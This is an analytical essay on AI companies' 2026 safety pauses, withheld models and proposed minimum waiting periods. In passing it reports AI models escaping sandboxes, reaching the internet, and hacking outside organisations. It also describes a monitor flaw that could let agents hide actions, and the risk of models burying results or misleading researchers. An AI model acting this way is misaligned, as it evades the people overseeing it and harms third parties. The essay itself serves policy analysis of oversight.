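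Rendall and colleagues dispute several of the beliefs behind that choice. They argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so its chance of winning may be much lower than American officials assume. They also cite analysts who think that spying would soon erase a lead, or that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a far superior AI. Either would make coming second less disastrous. If the rival responds by skipping its own tests, the official's 20-point gain shrinks or disappears while the added danger remains. A loss of control would also harm the country that won the race.

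The usual reply is that armed forces need equipment that works, so they are unlikely to take such risks. A commander has no use for a drone that attacks its own side, and armies have tested weapons for far longer than AI companies have tested models. The MRAP programme kept its mandatory steps during a war, and American law normally requires operational tests before a major weapon goes into full production. These protections are real, but they suit a vehicle that stays in service for 15 years better than a commercial model that its developer replaces after seven weeks.

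Military testing has also failed badly when there was no hurry. Between the world wars, the US Navy ran few live tests of its Mark 14 torpedo because each torpedo was expensive. After Pearl Harbor, submarine crews reported that the torpedoes passed under their targets or did not explode. In June 1942 officers in Australia, whose crews could die if the weapon failed, tested it themselves by firing some torpedoes through a fishing net, and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The navy needed until late 1943 to correct the other faults, partly because the bureau responsible for the torpedo blamed the crews.

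That pressure from users helps correct faults they can see. Soldiers will complain about a model that gives them wrong coordinates. They are much less likely to notice one that performs well while hiding what it is doing, or one that an intelligence service could steal. Operational tests mainly measure whether a system does its job, so a very capable model with bad aims might pass them easily.

The Manhattan Project offers some precedent for checking the worst case under wartime pressure. Before the Trinity test, Los Alamos scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth, and concluded that it was very unlikely. Theorists could do that work while others built the bomb, so it barely delayed the project. They could also base their calculations on well-understood physics, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether people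 would keep control of an AI system much more capable than humans.

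## Pauses, withheld models and minimum waiting periods

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training runs, kept models off the market and limited what their own staff could use, in one case for about four months. They did this while rivals, customers and investors gave them reasons to hurry, so these cases help show which pressures a developer can resist and what makes that possible.

### Six delays in one year

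| Delay | Trigger | Length | What continued | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos, from February | the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | about four months, to June | releases of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | anyone can check the release date, but only Anthropic knows when the model was ready |
| OpenAI pauses training of models meant for release, announced 18 August | the Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" in cybersecurity | two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI |
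| Anthropic suspends outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments, August | the discovery that Claude had broken into three organisations | several weeks | training in less risky environments | Anthropic |
| OpenAI stops training and internal use of its most capable models, 20 September | a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days | sales of released models, and tests of OpenAI's defences | OpenAI; outside reviewers had not verified its repairs to flaws they had found |
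| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | its researchers' worries about unauthorised behaviour | still in force on 18 November | sales of GPT-6 Astra | anyone can see that the model has not come out, but the reasons come from OpenAI |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model, November | none, by its own account; it wanted better security and alignment | at least six weeks, to January 2027 | releases of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November | evaluators working inside Anthropic might, but the public never saw the original date |

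The decisions about Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra are the clearest cases of a longer test window, because only they kept a particular model from customers. Pausing a training run gives engineers time to repair security before there is a new model to test. Anthropic disclosed in a post on 31 August that it had suspended cybersecurity evaluations, which stopped some safety testing altogether. The suspension was sensible while Claude could escape from the tests, but it would have shortened testing if the next launch date had not moved.

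The Mythos hold was the longest. By Amodei's own account, in an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 7 April Anthropic revealed that the unreleased model had taught itself to find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The hold was incomplete, because an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

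In August OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then assessed each type of work before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that staff must now pause a model's activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The new monitoring increases the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. On 7 August OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, and much of that work was still paused eleven days later. But Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, so these restrictions probably delayed its launch by four weeks at most.

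OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September to attack its own research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the internet. Even a pause this short can therefore reveal serious problems when the testers have the whole system to work on. Showing that no others remain is much harder. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two evaluators had not verified the repairs.

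Some news reports conflated several delays that Amodei described on 30 November. Besides the postponed training run, he wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the software that flags dangerous requests. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing. These two delays affect testing more directly than the postponed training run, but it is unclear how long either lasted. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had continued to update Mythos and Fable in recent months, so the pause on releases cannot have covered every new model for long.

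### What made waiting affordable

Half of the delays in the table followed an escape or a break-in. Axios reports that Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. After such an incident, a developer can expect customers, investigators and courts to ask what it has changed, so the developer has more to lose from another one. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI said its August measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the breach. That may be true of the standards, but OpenAI probably would not have stopped so much work that month if its agents had not escaped.

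Anthropic seems to have been able to withhold Mythos because it had a lead. Rivals have recently needed eight to ten weeks to pass a leading model, by Epoch's scores, and Anthropic held Mythos for nearly twice as long. Waiting would have been harder for a developer in second place, because it would have fallen further behind each week.

Ample cash probably helped Anthropic delay training, but the money from its stock listing did not prompt the delay. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus more than three weeks before its shares started trading, and could have paid for it with the cash it already held. OpenAI paused twice despite heavy losses, so a developer doesn't need to be profitable to stop for two weeks.

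In February 2025, Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a few days for safety testing, even though it was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion and competitors were hurrying out their own models. Its safety staff had warned Amodei that the model, then close to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. He told them to take the time they needed, and after nearly a week of tests they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Amodei found the decision painful. But the delay was short, and there is no sign that the investors had made their money conditional on a launch date.

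OpenAI may also have lost less than usual by waiting in September. Siddiqui's (2026) *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* reports that the company was so short of computing power after the Astra launch that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company already turning customers away cannot earn much by attracting more. OpenAI nevertheless said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face breach.

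It is harder to say whether rivals' pauses reduced the competitive disadvantage of waiting. Altman told staff in early September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, but the later delays started separately. Anthropic disclosed its training delay four weeks after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which may have made Anthropic less worried about falling behind. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition saying that no developer was in a position to slow down alone. An agreement between companies may also face legal obstacles. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that called for a slower pace, Amodei (2026) warned that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

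Fear of regulation is the weakest of the explanations, because both companies were publicly asking for common rules by the end of November. A voluntary delay could still help a company get the rules it prefers. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, reported by Politico in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In his November essay, Amodei asked for much more, including mandatory testing and a regulator that could block both releases and internal training.

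Anthropic also had its staff and its critics to consider. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices attract recruits, and that rivals copy a practice once they lose candidates over it. If he is right, a visible delay helps a company recruit, which makes up for some of what it loses by waiting, but only if its staff care about safety.

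### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally committed the company not to release a model it found too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. Anthropic later loosened some of the details. For example, it dropped a promise to define its fourth safety level before it built a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level-three protections in May 2025.

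The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the new version kept that pledge only if the company had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take over. In June it again argued that a pause by one company would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation that was needed. It added that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026) and that whoever continued in secret could inherit the lead.

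That is a reasonable objection to an open-ended promise, but the new condition leaves very little of the promise. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the condition will almost never hold, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise.

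Anthropic dropped its pledge in the same month it began withholding Mythos, and nine months later it postponed a training run, though no published rule required it to. Its executives evidently still delay models when they think a delay is worthwhile. But the decision is now largely theirs, so a launch date or a difficult quarter could change it more easily than it could have changed a written rule.

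### Rules that set a minimum time

Anthropic has since adopted a rule that, for 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the restriction does not cover security, alignment and safety work once the model is cleared for internal use. The rule gives people time, before a model helps build its successor, to look for signs that it might, for instance, bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends, two of the dangers that Transformer describes. The rule does not delay the model's public release.

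Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Separating safety work from other research is difficult even for an honest company, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Researchers could also work with a version saved a few days before training ended, if the rule covers only the finished model.

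Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of the same kind, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. Unlike the 30 days of voluntary government access, this wait could continue after a model went on sale. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements, unless lawmakers compared each model with the last one that had completed a full wait. A developer might also declare a model finished early to start the wait and then keep training it, which resembles the response to mandatory delays that Qi predicted. If the law covered only a developer's own research, the developer could sell the model to another AI company, which could use it for research immediately.

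The length of the wait would matter a great deal at the present pace of releases. Suppose a developer finishes a model every seven weeks and the wait applies to each one. With a 14-day wait, its researchers could use the newest model about 70% of the time. With a 60-day wait they would usually use the previous model, and with a 90-day wait the model before that. Either of the longer waits would allow two or three months to find faults in a new model before it wrote code for its successors.

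Of the rules discussed here, only the European Union's code of practice specifies a length for the testing itself, which is 20 business days for most systemic risks. It protects the period before a model reaches the European market. However, a developer could argue that its case is an exception, or give evaluators access for 20 days but limit their use of the model so tightly that they complete only a week's work. Signing the code is also voluntary. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that its risk assessments may take place throughout a model's life, including after deployment. Spreading tests out like this is good practice, but it makes it harder for a regulator to determine when the 20 days began.

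OpenAI's own system does not set a number of days. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sealed computers without live internet access, because it does not yet know how the model behaves. It relies more on the model's alignment as more people get access. OpenAI also asks for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

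A review of this kind can take as long as the evidence requires, whereas a 14-day wait ends on day 14 even if nobody has looked at the model. But without a minimum length, a review can be cut short to meet a launch date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, the company's leaders can reject an internal safety group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Someone in a hurry could also describe practical work as research to skip the review for internal use. To guard against both rushed reviews and waits in which nobody examines the model, a developer could require a minimum number of days and a completed review before the model moves on.

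### Häggström's arithmetic

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from improving itself. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He considers this estimate optimistic, because there may be fewer than six generations left and because it assumes that research stops completely during each wait.

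The real gain is probably much smaller, because the staff and older models would continue the research. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. On the central estimate, losing all of that help for 14 days would set progress back by five to six days. Anthropic would lose only the newest model's share of the help, so the gain from six generations of waiting might be a month at most.

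Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent advancing alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. By Häggström's method of counting, a wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would add 12 to 18 months over six generations, which falls within that range. With Anthropic's 14 days, it would take 26 generations to add one year.

Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment and a "first small step", and says Anthropic may lengthen the period. He rejects stopping altogether because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely. Häggström replies that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the destruction, whatever others do. How persuasive that argument is depends on how likely one thinks the disaster is and whether the companies that continued would be more dangerous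 than Anthropic.

But Amodei's case against stopping does not explain why the wait should be 14 days rather than 30. Anthropic gave up about four months of a lead with Mythos and at least six weeks with its next model, and it survived the Mythos hold comfortably. Waiting another 16 days before using each new model for research would be a much smaller sacrifice, especially since Anthropic could sell the model in the meantime.

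### A delay outsiders cannot see

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start, so the company's statements are the only evidence of a pause. The same is true of the 14 days, because the announcement doesn't specify who checks them or records which work used the new model. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two updated models in November.

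A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior people from the teams that build its models. Many employees would therefore know if training had gone ahead on schedule, and several former employees have already criticised the company in public. This would make a secret training run risky, but Anthropic could easily exaggerate how firm the November date had been.

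The complaint about products is weaker. A model whose training starts in January would not have been on sale in November anyway, so we should expect releases to continue through the first months of a real delay. A real delay should show up later as a longer gap before the next generation of Claude, unless Anthropic makes up the time elsewhere. If it did so by shortening the tests at the end, the six weeks spent improving security would leave less time for testing.

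Amodei proposes to address the problem of verification with embedded evaluators, outsiders with "employee-like access" who check whether a company follows its own safety practices. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have people inside Anthropic. METR was there while the company was deciding on the delay, so it may have been able to see the original schedule. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator could use a dated log of the research jobs that used the model to confirm a 14-day wait without learning any trade secrets.

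### Google's autumn releases

Many in the industry doubt that rivals will wait for a developer that slows down, and Google's behaviour supports them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the reaction to Amodei's essay, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. The total may include models with restricted access, since Google's flagship, Argon, was still being evaluated in late October. The releases came after Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

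Release dates show only that Google did not stop selling new models. It may still have tested them for longer than before or slowed its training. Anthropic released new models during the same weeks, so by this measure it did not wait either.

Google's releases did not end the other companies' delays. OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Neon came out, and Anthropic announced its postponement twelve days later. Both already had strong models on sale, which made waiting easier. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind, which suggests that the company does not expect to keep bearing the disadvantage of delay alone.

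Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects instead that Amodei's plan depends on officials who have not been aligned themselves. He also argues that rules only large developers can afford to follow would protect those developers from competition. Amodei would limit the law to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups but still burden a company trying to catch up. In one respect, a 90-day wait hinders such a company less than it hinders the leader, because the company can use other developers' published models for its research during the wait.

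Anthropic has said it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. By then it will know whether Google's new models have taken any of its customers, and it will be preparing its first quarterly results as a listed company.
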